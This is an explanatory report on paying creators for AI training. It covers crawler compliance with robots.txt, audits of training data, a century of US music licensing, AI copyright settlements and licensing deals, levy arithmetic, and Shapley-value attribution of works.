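In TollBit's figures for all regions, the share of AI bots' requests that went against robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports a share of about 30 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User.

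Some of that rise may come from a change in the mix of visitors. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15 per cent, while user-triggered fetches for live answers rose by around 33 per cent. Suppose that training crawlers ignore the rules in 5 per cent of requests and user-triggered fetchers in 40 per cent. If fetchers grow from a fifth of the traffic to two fifths, the overall rate rises from 12 to 19 per cent even though no bot has changed its behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in July that training crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic, according to the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security. That share is large enough to justify a separate figure for them, but TollBit's published totals do not include one. Rightsholders who cite the 30 per cent as evidence about training are therefore claiming more than it supports.

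### What an obedient crawler leaves open

Even if every AI developer's crawlers obeyed every robots.txt file, developers could still train on works whose owners had opted out. *Putting GenAI on Notice* calls the file "a leaky solution" because it stops only direct scraping, and a developer can get a copy from somebody who already has one. Two such sources are the blog that copied the photographer's picture and the old releases of Common Crawl.

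An experiment with live chatbot answers shows how an AI company can get a site's text through other companies even when the site refuses its crawler. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and firms. The server gave each visiting program slightly different details, telling one, for example, that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. When a chatbot later repeated a detail, the researchers could look up which program had received it.

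Eighteen of the 22 chatbots they tried gave usable answers. Ten of those returned details that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. The researchers then took half of the sites offline and barred all bots from the other half. Twelve of the 18 kept returning content from both groups. DuckDuckGo's assistant, Duck.ai, stopped for both groups and resumed when the sites came back.

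Seiden and colleagues note that this does not prove that any crawler broke the rules, because the search engines had already indexed the sites and the researchers waited only a week or two after each change before asking again. The result still matters to owners who want to keep a page out of chatbots, because blocking a developer's own crawler does not remove the copy in a search engine's index. Most publishers would lose their readers if they left the search engine as well. The experiment covered chatbots' answers, not training, but the accusation mentioned earlier, that Brave sold news articles as training data, also involves a search engine's copies.

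Developers can also obtain text from companies that crawl the web for others. TollBit's latest figures cover bots from 40 scraping vendors. A developer whose own crawler always obeys robots.txt could still train on text from a vendor that ignores it, and the publisher could identify at most the vendor from its logs.

Site owners who don't trust crawler operators to obey opt-outs can have a company such as Cloudflare block the bots. PPC Land reports that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare planned to block training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with advertisements on sites new to its network. Cloudflare says Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot collect pages for both search and training, so customers who choose to block training would also block those crawlers unless they opted out of the change. That may push the search companies to separate their crawlers, but until they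 do, site owners have to choose between refusing training and appearing in search.

Publishers may lose traffic when they block AI crawlers in robots.txt, even though it lists search and training crawlers under separate names. PPC Land cites researchers at Rutgers and Wharton who found that news publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers.

### An audit of the training data

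None of these tests shows whether opted-out works end up in a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that companies running commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't publish what the crawlers fetch or store. Outsiders can look for traces in a model's answers, and one group found language models that had memorised text from sites that restrict AI crawlers. But the text might have been in the data before the restriction, or have come from another site. Finding no traces would be even weaker evidence, since a model may be unable to repeat an article it was trained on. Seiden and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to training, and in principle it could, but a model is unlikely to retain an invented detail that appears on only one small site.

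An audit therefore needs access to the training data. Lee and colleagues could demonstrate part of the method on the collection of image links described in the last section because it is public. They requested the robots.txt of every server belonging to its 50 most common hosts. In the smaller of two samples, 81,273 of 96,436 requests returned a non-empty file, and they recorded whether each file barred all, some or none of the crawlers it listed. They read the files as they stood at the time of the study, but an auditor would need the version in force when a crawler fetched each item. Archives of old robots.txt files, like those that Longpre and colleagues used, could supply many of these versions.

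An auditor would start with works whose owners have refused training use, rather than with the developer's list of sources. A random sample could come from sites whose archived robots.txt files bar training crawlers, and from creators who have refused through a register or their collecting society. The developer would have to disclose the web address of each document in the final training set, when it was collected and who collected it. The auditor would then search the set for the works themselves, using codes like TDM.ai's for pictures and matching passages for text, because searching only for the original addresses would miss copies posted elsewhere, such as a photograph on a blog.

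Suppose an auditor searches a developer's training data for 10,000 works whose owners have refused AI training, and finds 300. Of these, 180 were collected before the owner refused, 90 were copied from other people's websites, and 25 came from a vendor that fetched them after the refusal. The developer's own crawler took the last five in breach of robots.txt. A report covering only that crawler would show almost perfect compliance, with five breaches in 10,000 works, while the creators would count all 300 as used against their wishes. The remedies also differ. The developer could remove the 180 by checking old data against current refusals, but to find the 90 copies it would have to match the works themselves.

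If the auditor found none of the 10,000 works, and the matching was reliable, fewer than three in 10,000 refused works would very probably be in the training set. The auditor could check the matching by planting new texts before the next round of data collection. They could publish the texts on sites that bar all crawlers from the first day, and put copies of some of them on sites that allow all crawlers. If the search found a text that was only on the closed sites, some crawler in the supply chain would have ignored the refusal. If it found only texts that had been copied, the crawlers would have obeyed the refusal, but the texts would have been collected from the open sites.

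Developers would object that a list of their sources is a trade secret and that the data contain personal information. The auditor could run the search on the developer's computers and publish only the counts for each route. The developer would still have to prove that the data it opened to the auditor were the data it had trained on, for example by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of them when training began.

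## What a century of music licensing shows

No country yet runs a compulsory licence for AI training, and collective licences for it have few customers, so supporters and critics of both rely mainly on predictions. The music business has used both for more than a century. Its history shows how much the schemes paid, how much of the money failed to reach the right people, and what songwriters and performers could refuse.

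A recorded track involves two copyrights. One covers the song's notes and words and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recording and usually belongs to a record label. The Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018) explains that pay and control in the US depend on market forces, private contracts, copyright law and competition law. The rules also differ by use. A band doesn't need the songwriter's consent to release its own version of a song that somebody else has already recorded. A radio station needs a licence from a collecting society, and a film producer has to negotiate with the publisher.

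### Piano rolls and the two-cent fee

At the start of the twentieth century, many Americans owned player pianos, which played themselves from rolls of perforated paper. The companies that made the rolls paid songwriters nothing. The publisher White-Smith sued one of them, Apollo, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1908. The Court held that making and selling a roll did not copy the song, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law* recounts. The justices thought a copy had to be something people could read. Courts in Munich and London have since disagreed on a similar question about model weights, which people can't read either.

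Congress reversed the result in the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave songwriters control over mechanical reproductions of their songs. (Lawyers still call payments for these copies mechanical royalties.) But the Aeolian Company, the leading roll maker, had already signed exclusive contracts with many of the main publishers. Congress feared a monopoly, so once a songwriter had allowed one company to record a song, the Act let any other company record it for two cents a copy.

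A songwriter could still refuse the first recording. An equivalent rule for AI would let a novelist refuse every developer, but if she licensed one, she would have to accept the rest at the official price. India's plan doesn't let owners refuse even the first developer.

The fee stayed at two cents until 1 January 1978, while prices rose about sevenfold. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1800-*, a table published by one of the regional banks of the US central bank, gives a price index of 27 for 1909, 196.0 for 1978 and 1001.3 for 2026. To keep its value, the fee would have had to rise like this:

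```
1978: 2 cents × (196.0 ÷ 27)  = 14.5 cents
2026: 2 cents × (1001.3 ÷ 27) = 74 cents
```

The figures for 1909 and 2026 are estimates. The official index starts in 1913. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* gives 9.9 for that year and 65.2 for 1978, so two cents in 1913 would be equivalent to 13.2 cents in 1978. On either calculation, the fee had lost about six sevenths of its value by the time Congress replaced it.

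The new fee in 1978 was 2.75 cents a song, or half a cent per minute of playing time if that came to more, according to *Sec. 115* of the U.S. Code. That was only about a fifth of the original fee adjusted for inflation. The fee has roughly kept up with prices since then, so songwriters have never recovered the value they lost in the first 69 years. However, it stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022 while prices rose by 45 per cent. The 2.75 cents of 1978 would be about 14 cents today, and Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026) gives the rate for 2027 as 13.6 cents a song or 2.62 cents a minute, whichever is larger.

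Songwriters might not have been able to negotiate a fee that kept up with inflation. A piano roll held one tune and an LP held about a dozen, so a record company might have resisted paying 14 cents, the inflation-adjusted value of Congress's original two-cent fee, for each tune. But the two-cent fee did hold private deals down. Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, described it in her 2005 testimony, *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, as a ceiling on the rate in negotiated licences. It capped the price for nearly everybody, even though companies rarely used the compulsory licence before the late 1960s because the law attached such strict conditions to it. Opponents of a compulsory licence for AI training warn that it would cap prices in the same way.

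The compulsory licence also proved hard to abolish. The Copyright Office recommended ending it in 1961, but Congress kept it. By then record companies had relied on it for half a century. The fee for discs and downloads now depends less on Congress. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the fee and adjusts it every year for the cost of living (*Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms*, 2025). India's planned rate committee could do the same, though it wouldn't need to if it set the fee as a percentage of revenue.

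### Notices for millions of songs

The old licence required the user to send a separate notice for each song. A record company with a few hundred new tracks a year could manage that, but a streaming service wants millions of songs at launch. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* called this "a daunting task" in 2015. Publishers also complained to the Office that they could neither control their songs nor ask for more money, and that they had no right to audit the companies that paid them.

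Music services often knew which recording they were playing but not who owned the song. A label supplies the recording, but the song may belong to four writers with three publishers. If the Copyright Office's public records did not identify an owner, the law let the service file its notice with the Office instead of sending it to the owner. Owners could then claim royalties only on copies made after they were identified. Technology companies filed tens of millions of these notices. India's plan to pay only rightsholders who register would treat an unregistered blogger much like these unidentified owners.

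After several lawsuits by songwriters and publishers, Congress passed the Music Modernization Act in 2018. Streaming services can now get a single blanket licence that covers every song. A non-profit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), collects the royalties, runs a public database of who owns which songs, and pays the owners. The services cover its running costs, so it doesn't deduct them from royalties.

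The Copyright Office wanted publishers to be able to withdraw from the collective system for streaming and downloads and negotiate their own licences. Congress did not give them that option. A publisher can sign a separate deal with a service, but if the talks fail, the service can still use the songs at the official rate.

Under the Act, services could also qualify for limits on their liability for past infringement by handing over the royalties they had been holding for owners they couldn't find, as Pandora's *Mechanical Licensing Collective’s $424.4 Million Unmatched Royalty Collection* explains. In February 2021, the MLC (2021) announced that 20 services had transferred $424,384,787, along with records of the plays that had earned it. Apple Music sent more than $163 million and Spotify more than $152 million, according to Billboard's *MLC Receives Over $424M Unmatched Black Box Streaming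 Royalties*. These sums exclude what the companies had already paid to settle lawsuits.

The MLC has spent five years trying to find the owners. Its *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026) reports that the MLC has matched and paid nearly $236 million, 59 per cent of a total it now puts at $397 million. It has paid over 97 per cent of the money for 2008 to 2012, but only 56 per cent for 2013 to 2017. About $160 million still has no confirmed recipient.

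Current royalties are matched at a much higher rate because services report every month and the database has grown. In 2025 the MLC matched 85 per cent of royalties at the first attempt and 90 per cent after trying again, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*. The MLC (2026) reports an average match rate of nearly 92 per cent since 2021, and says it has 85,000 members and more than 53 million songs in its database. It has processed over $4 billion, so the unmatched 8 per cent would be about $320 million.

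From 2027 the MLC will begin distributing royalties that it can't match to their owners, starting with those for January 2021. Less than $7 million remains from that month, according to the MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead Market Share Distributions*. The MLC says each song that earned royalties from a service that month will receive a proportional share of what is left. If a hit earned 1 per cent of a service's matched royalties, its owners will also get 1 per cent of the unmatched money from that service. Most of the money will go to the owners of popular songs, although some of it belongs to obscure songwriters with incomplete paperwork.

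Music publishers stand to gain from the distribution of unmatched money, and by law they hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board. Songwriters hold the other four. The Act offers two safeguards. Publishers must pass at least half of the unmatched money they receive to songwriters, and the Copyright Office periodically reviews whether the MLC should keep its role. The board could also have made the first distribution in 2023, but it has waited longer. A fund for AI training would need a rule for unmatched money too, and the rule would probably matter much more, because if the fund could identify only a tenth of the owners, the rule would determine who got nearly all the money.

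### How audiobooks reduced royalties for songs

A fee set as a percentage of revenue rises with prices, but the licensee can lower the fee by changing what counts as revenue. Spotify and the MLC have been arguing about this in court since May 2024.

The MLC's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out the formula. To calculate the pool of royalties, a service takes whichever is larger of two amounts: a percentage of its own revenue, or a percentage of what it pays record labels for the recordings. Minimum payments also apply. If the service sells music together with something else, only the music's share of the revenue counts:

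```
music's share = price of music alone ÷ (price of music alone + price of the rest alone)
```

If the service does not sell the other product separately, it must use the average price of the closest comparable products or, if there are none, a reasonable estimate made in good faith.

In November 2023 Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its American Premium plans without raising the price, and kept paying royalties on all the revenue. In March 2024 it launched a plan called Audiobooks Access for $9.99. It then began reporting Premium as a bundle of music and audiobooks, pricing the audiobooks at $9.99. That cut music's share of the $10.99 individual plan to 52.4 per cent.

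The royalty depends heavily on that price. The table applies the formula to the $10.99 plan using other prices the two sides have mentioned in the dispute.

| Price given to the audiobooks | Where the price comes from | Music's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $14.95 | Audible Premium Plus, a rival service | 42.4% |
| $9.99 | Spotify's Audiobooks Access | 52.4% |
| $7.95 | Audible Plus, a cheaper rival plan | 58.0% |
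| $1.00 | The rise in Premium's price some months later | 91.7% |
| None | Spotify's own reports before March 2024 | 100% |

At a royalty rate of 15 per cent, close to the real one, the royalty calculated from revenue is $1.65 per subscriber when all the revenue counts and 86 cents when 52.4 per cent does. The actual fall may be smaller because of the minimum payments and the amount linked to the labels' fees.

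The MLC argues that the price of Audiobooks Access can't be used as the price of audiobooks alone, because its subscribers also get music. Boles (2026), in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, reports that Spotify defends the $9.99 price by pointing to what its rivals charge. Publishers and streaming services had agreed to a lower rate for bundles in a 2022 settlement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins audiobook bundling lawsuit as court dismisses legal action*.

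In January 2025 Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the MLC's first complaint. She found that audiobook streaming had "more than token value", which made Premium a bundle (Hypebot's *MLC Spotify lawsuit dismissed, bundled royalties unchanged* (2025)). She later let the MLC challenge the $9.99 instead. On 1 September 2026 she refused to allow an early appeal on whether Premium is a bundle, but the argument over its value continues (Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026)).

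The publishers' trade association estimated in June 2026 that the change had cost publishers and songwriters about $480 million. Spotify's *Q2 2026 6K Filing* (2026), a report to investors, gives a similar estimate. The company would owe about €473 million for March 2024 to June 2026, plus any penalties and interest, if the courts finally decided that Premium was not a bundle. Its direct deals with publishers would offset part of that.

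Publishers could not respond by withdrawing their songs, because the licence is compulsory. They still had some leverage because they could refuse uses it does not cover, such as lyrics and music videos. Warner Chappell, Kobalt, Sony Music Publishing and Universal's publishing company all signed direct American deals with Spotify in 2025. According to Boles, the trade association thinks most of the money from these deals pays for those additional uses and does not make up for the lost royalties. The remaining right to refuse seems to have helped mainly publishers large enough to get their own deal.

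AI companies could use the same manoeuvre to reduce a royalty charged as a percentage of AI revenue. A company that builds a model into an office program could assign a high price to the spreadsheets and a low one to the model. The music formula has two defences worth copying, a minimum payment and a second calculation based on something the company can't easily relabel, though they didn't prevent a dispute worth hundreds of millions. Licensees can also ask for changes when the rates come up for review. Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google have filed their proposals for 2028 to 2032 (Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026)).

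### ASCAP, the radio boycott and the courts

Songwriters also have a right to payment when somebody performs their songs in public. No songwriter could collect from every dance hall in the country, so in 1914 a group that included the composer Victor Herbert founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). Restaurants refused to pay, arguing that diners were paying for food. Herbert won in the Supreme Court in 1917, where Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the music was part of what the customers paid for.

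By the late 1930s ASCAP controlled most of the popular songs on American radio, and it asked broadcasters to pay about twice as much from 1941. The broadcasters had prepared by founding a rival society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939, and on 1 January 1941 most stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs. For about ten months, they played BMI's new catalogue and old tunes that were out of copyright, including Stephen Foster's. ASCAP then settled for far less than it had demanded.

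Although ASCAP held the rights to nearly everything people wanted to hear, it lost to broadcasters who could manage without its music for a year. AI developers may find it easier to hold out, since they can use openly licensed writing and text that their models generate, and they don't have to satisfy listeners every evening. But the boycott helped some creators, because BMI signed country and blues songwriters whom ASCAP had largely ignored.

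The Justice Department had also brought competition cases against ASCAP and BMI, and in 1941 each accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Under the decrees, as later amended, both societies must license anyone who applies and charge similar customers similar fees. If a society and an applicant can't agree on a price, a federal judge sets it in a rate court. ASCAP has had a rate court since 1950 and BMI since 1994. The Copyright Office complained in 2015 that an applicant could play the music without paying until the negotiations ended or a judge set an interim fee.

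Songwriters can decline to join a society, or can leave, but the decrees took away most of the societies' power to refuse licences, so members can't have their society turn down a radio station. Regulators would not let a seller with so large a share of the market refuse, and in practice the voluntary collective licence became close to compulsory. Competition authorities might well impose the same terms on a society that represented most of the books or news that developers want.

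Around 2011, some of the largest music publishers wanted to withdraw only their digital rights from ASCAP and BMI, so that they could negotiate directly with the internet radio service Pandora while the two societies went on licensing ordinary radio. ASCAP changed its rules to let them. In 2013 two federal judges in New York ruled that the decrees did not allow partial withdrawal, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on ASCAP in 2015. A publisher had to let a society license its music to all users or leave altogether, and leaving would have meant finding another way to collect from thousands of stations, bars and shops.

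The Copyright Office sided with the publishers and recommended letting them withdraw on-demand streaming rights, but the decrees have stayed in force. An author might similarly want a society to license photocopying in schools but not AI training. Societies in Britain and Sweden ask for a separate mandate for AI, so authors there have that choice. They could lose it if a regulator required a society to offer its whole repertoire for every use.

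Rate courts can set different prices for music even when they have decades of earlier licences to compare. In 2014 a New York judge set Pandora's fee to ASCAP at 1.85 per cent of revenue, after ASCAP had asked for up to 3 per cent. A year later another judge in the same court set Pandora's fee to BMI, whose repertoire is of similar importance, at 2.5 per cent.

ASCAP and BMI pay songwriters well by one measure. Both send the writer's half of the royalties directly to the writer, so a publisher can't keep it to recover an advance. Their record on governance is more mixed. ASCAP's board chose its own successors until the 1941 decree gave members a vote. Broadcasters, who were BMI's customers, owned it for more than 80 years, until a group led by the private equity firm New Mountain Capital bought it in 2024 without a vote by its songwriters.

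### Direct payment of performers

A singer who didn't write the song gets none of the songwriter's royalties. American law gave recordings no performance right until 1995, and the right Congress created then doesn't cover ordinary radio stations. Congress also created a compulsory licence for internet radio and similar digital services that choose the tracks themselves. They can play any released recording if they follow certain rules and pay a fee for each play. The Copyright Royalty Board sets the fee, which is a fraction of a cent. Services that let listeners pick a particular track on demand have to negotiate with the labels.

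A non-profit called SoundExchange collects the money and divides it in shares fixed by statute. The owner of the recording, usually a label, gets 50 per cent. The featured performers get 45 per cent, and the last 5 per cent goes to session musicians and backing singers.

Suppose a recording earns $1,000 in a year from internet radio under a compulsory licence. SoundExchange sends the band $450, even if the band still owes its label an advance. If the same recording earns the label $1,000 from an on-demand service, the band's share depends on its contract. With a royalty of 20 per cent, the band would earn $200, which the label could keep until it had recovered the advance. The band is better off under the compulsory licence, as long as the compulsory fee isn't much lower than the negotiated one.

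In 2015 the Copyright Office called this scheme one of the few parts of American music licensing that seemed to work reasonably well, but it also found gaps. The statute gives record producers no share, so a producer depended on the artist asking SoundExchange to redirect some of the money. Congress wrote that practice into law only in 2018. Any law that fixed shares for AI training would have to name the translators, illustrators and editors it meant to pay, or they would depend on the goodwill of somebody it did name. The Office also recommended letting SoundExchange cut off services that don't pay, which the statute did not allow.

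Labels can also get round the fixed shares by licensing an internet radio company directly, since the fee then goes to the label. The Office reported that songwriters and artists were worried about how publishers and labels would divide the money from direct deals, especially advances and company shares. It proposed letting songwriters and artists choose to receive their part through a collecting society, whatever deal their publisher or label had signed. Open Future's plan for a claim that authors can't waive has the same purpose.

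In 2007 the Copyright Royalty Board set rates that small internet stations said would exceed their entire income. Congress then passed two laws that let SoundExchange negotiate lower rates with them. A flat fee per play was fairly easy to collect, but hobbyists and large companies paid the same rate.

### Levies on tapes and recorders

Rightsholders can't license what people copy at home because, as Gervais and Finlay point out, they could never monitor someone copying a whole music catalogue onto a blank CD or a phone. West Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment in 1965, and many European countries followed. Collecting societies generally share out the levy money based on what people probably copied, which they estimate from sales, broadcasts and surveys.

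The American levy failed. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, makers of digital audio recorders pay 2 per cent of the wholesale price, makers of blank digital media pay 3 per cent, and copyright owners can't sue people for non-commercial home copying of music. But the law defined the recorders narrowly. In 1999 an appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, fell outside the definition because it copied music from a computer, and the Act did not cover computers. Listeners moved to computers and MP3 players, so the levy applied only to equipment that few people bought.

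European levies survived because societies and lawmakers could extend them to new devices, but each extension brought lawsuits. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could not apply the levy indiscriminately, for example to discs sold to businesses for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. In a 2014 Dutch case, it ruled that a country can't treat copies from unlawful sources as permitted private copying and charge a levy for them. If judges applied the same rule to AI, a European levy on AI companies would not cover training on books from pirate libraries, and the books' authors could still sue.

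A levy also depends on politicians. Spain abolished its levy on copying equipment at the end of 2011 and paid compensation from the state budget instead, which cut the annual sum from about €115 million to €5 million. The Court of Justice rejected this in 2016 because the cost fell on all taxpayers, whether or not they made copies, and Spain brought back a levy the following year. Rightsholders had nothing they could withhold in response, because people would have kept copying at home anyway.

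### Differences between playing a song and training on it

Music royalties depend on counting plays. When somebody plays a track, the service logs which recording it was. The MLC then matches the recording to a song in its database, as BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties* describes. A song with 1 per cent of the plays on a service gets about 1 per cent of that service's pool.

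Training produces no such count. The software passes each document through the model once or a few times, whether it is a prize-winning report or a washing machine manual. A developer could report these numbers, but they would be nearly equal and would not show what each document contributed. Paying by the word would give a long legal disclaimer more money than a poem. The software that STIM uses to trace generated music back to human songs might one day provide something like a count, if anyone finds a way to check it.

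The blank-tape levy is the closest musical precedent, since collecting societies never knew what people taped either. But they could reasonably estimate it from sales and radio play, because people tend to copy the music they buy and hear on the radio. It is much less clear how to estimate a work's influence on a language model. Payments based on website traffic or book sales would favour famous writers, though the model may have learned as much from thousands of unknown ones.

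Rights holders would also be harder to identify than in music. The MLC can't work out who should receive about 8 per cent of its royalties, even though it handles titled songs that were released for money and most of their owners know that royalties exist. A web dataset contains anonymous comments, reposted articles and pages from which cleaning software has removed the author's name, and most of the people who wrote them have never dealt with a collecting society.

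A cover version brings a song new listeners under its own title, and the songwriter earns more as the cover becomes more popular. Training on an article brings it no readers, and the model may go on to write articles that compete with it. Two cents a copy was a low rate, but the total payment grew with the number of copies sold. A single payment for training would stay the same however many users the model later attracted, so a share of revenue suits training better.

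Finally, a streaming service can remove a song in an afternoon, but a developer can't take one writer's work out of a finished model. Under the American licence for songs, a service that stops paying can lose its permission, and it then has to stop playing the music or face claims for infringement. To give a collecting society the same power over a developer that stops paying, the law would have to let the society stop sales of the whole model, and a court would hesitate to do that over an unpaid fee.

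## How much creators would be paid and who would receive it

Anyone setting a fee for AI training will look first at what AI companies already pay. The published sums are hard to use because companies pay for three different things, often in one contract. A training fee covers permission to copy works into a dataset. An access fee covers a supply of pages, often new ones, that an AI assistant can open to answer questions. A settlement ends a legal claim over something the company has done.

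### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest known payment, $1.5 billion, settled the piracy claim in Bartz v. Anthropic. Authors and publishers gave up their claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying of listed books, up to 25 August 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). They kept any claim over what Claude writes and anything Anthropic does later. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, and says it used neither library to train its commercial models.

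The settlement doesn't license any future training, and its payments are a poor guide to what a book is worth to a developer, because a bestseller and an obscure monograph earn the same amount. The judge who approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 compared the expected $3,000 a book with $750, the least a court can normally award for an infringed work. Companies pay for pirated books because American law sets penalties for infringement, regardless of how much a model learned from each book.

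Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), on a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reproduces this calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan:

```
settlement fund                      $1,500,000,000
legal fees, costs and awards          − $122,461,308
left for claimants                   $1,377,538,692
÷ 440,490 works claimed            = $3,127 a work
```

For trade and university press books, the author and the publisher each get half unless they agree otherwise. For educational titles, the publishing contract decides the split. An author whose contract has ended gets the full payment. Most authors with a current contract can expect about $1,560 a book. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. Many authors resent the equal split, though half is well above the usual royalty on a sale.

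Rightsholders claimed 91.3 per cent of the 482,460 listed works, a very high rate for a class action. But these owners were the easiest to find, because the list included only books with an American copyright registration. Some authors got nothing because their publishers had never registered their books. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and three appeals in August 2026 threatened to delay the payments.

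### Fees for training and for access

Book deals come closest to showing a price for training alone. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each, half of a $5,000 fee, to let an AI company train on a book for three years. The $3,127 from Anthropic is a similar amount, but it compensates for a past wrong and gives the company no right to use the book again.

News deals are harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. It also reported that Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times was worth $20 million to $25 million a year.

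| Deal | Reported sum | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and book owners, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Past copying of pirated books |
| HarperCollins and an AI company, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | Training |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly credits | Live answers and improving OpenAI's products |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training and live answers |
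| Shutterstock and several developers, 2023 | $104 million in the year | Training |
| Warner Music and Suno, 2025 | Not public | End of a lawsuit, and a licence |

The two news deals don't fit the description in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), which treats licensing deals as payments for training that don't cover live answers. News Corp's agreement averages $50 million a year. If $40 million of that paid for fresh articles and the use of well-known titles, training would account for $10 million. Training could as easily account for $40 million, and outsiders can't tell how the payment is divided.

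The stock image agency Shutterstock pays its photographers and illustrators from a Contributor Fund, according to how much of their material is in the datasets it sells. Suppose it passed on a fifth of the $104 million and the datasets held 500 million images. Each image would earn about four cents, and the illustrator with forty drawings would get $1.66.

The record labels' agreements are the least useful for setting a rate. Universal and Warner settled with the music generator Udio in late 2025, and Warner settled with Suno that November. Each deal ended a lawsuit and included a licence for new services, but the companies didn't publish the prices. A musician can't tell how much of the money compensates for past copying, or whether the label will share that part.

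### A levy in round numbers

A levy would replace private prices with a formula. All the figures here are invented. AI companies earn €20 billion a year from products that the levy covers, and the rate is 2 per cent:

```
levy:           €20 billion × 2%           = €400 million
running costs:  €400 million × 10%         = €40 million
left to share:                               €360 million
authors' half:  €360 million × 50%         = €180 million
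per author:     €180 million ÷ 3 million   = €60 a year
```

Changing any of these assumptions changes the payment in proportion. A 10 per cent rate would give each author €300. If only 300,000 of the three million authors registered, as might happen under India's plan, those who registered would get €600 each and the rest would get nothing. Guaranteeing authors their half by law matters as much as doubling the rate would, because publishers could otherwise keep most of the money.

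Equal payments don't account for how much each person wrote. If the authors' money covered 200 million works (roughly the number of documents in the Pile) containing 180 billion tokens, it would come to 90 cents per work or one euro per thousand tokens. A third method would base payment on each work's measured effect on the model. For this method, the table assumes that an auditor credits the poet with half a millionth of the total value, the journalist with one millionth and the novelist with five millionths.

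| Author | Output | Equal shares | Per work | Per token | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | 50 poems, 10,000 tokens | €60 | €45 | €10 | €90 |
| Journalist | 1,000 articles, 1 million tokens | €60 | €900 | €1,000 | €180 |
| Novelist | 5 novels, 600,000 tokens | €60 | €4.50 | €600 | €900 |

The novelist gets 200 times as much from the same levy under one method as under another. The simple methods are also easy to exploit. If the fund pays per work, the novelist can publish each chapter separately, and if it pays per token, anyone can fill a website with machine-written text and claim a share.

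*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests taxing activities that are easy to measure rather than trying to trace AI's effect on each creator. It adds that firms that pay creators or disclose their data sources could get credits. This approach makes the money easier to collect, but someone still has to decide how to divide it.

People also disagree about whether payment should reflect what creators contributed to a model or the income they lose to it. An illustrator may lose most of her commissions to image generators that learned almost nothing from her forty drawings, so a payment for her loss could be large while one for her contribution would be tiny. *Remuneration for AI Training* (2026), a handbook chapter about journalists, favours paying people whose work AI displaces, even though some of the training text came from other kinds of writers. The chapter justifies this as solidarity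 among authors, but novelists whose books trained the same model might disagree.

### Measuring one work's contribution

The most direct way to measure a work's contribution to a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. Doing this for millions of works would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with methods called influence functions. These calculate how the model's weights would have to shift to make a sentence it generated more likely, and how a training document shifted the weights. If the two shifts point the same way, the document gets a high score.

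Valuing works by removing one at a time can leave creators unpaid when their works contain the same facts. In an invented example, a model is trained on two newspaper reports of a flood, which contain the same facts, and a survey of the river. Either report raises the model's score on questions about the flood by 60 points, and having both adds nothing more. The survey adds 40. Removing one report doesn't change the score because the other remains, so this method would pay both newspapers nothing.

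The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, avoids this by crediting each work with the average number of points it adds across every possible order of adding the works.

| Order | Report A | Report B | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, survey | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, survey, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, survey | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, survey, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Survey, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Survey, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
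| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Each newspaper would get €30 of a €100 fee, and the surveyor would get €40. But the method measures value and doesn't account for authorship. If report B were an unauthorised copy of report A, the copier would still get €30, half of what the real author should have received.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed using Shapley values to pay copyright owners. Their scheme values a set of works by how likely a model trained on that set alone would be to produce the same output as the full model. In tests with four painters, the painter whose style the picture most resembled received the largest share. In tests with five text collections, medical abstracts earned the most for a medical text, while a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value and would be paid nothing.

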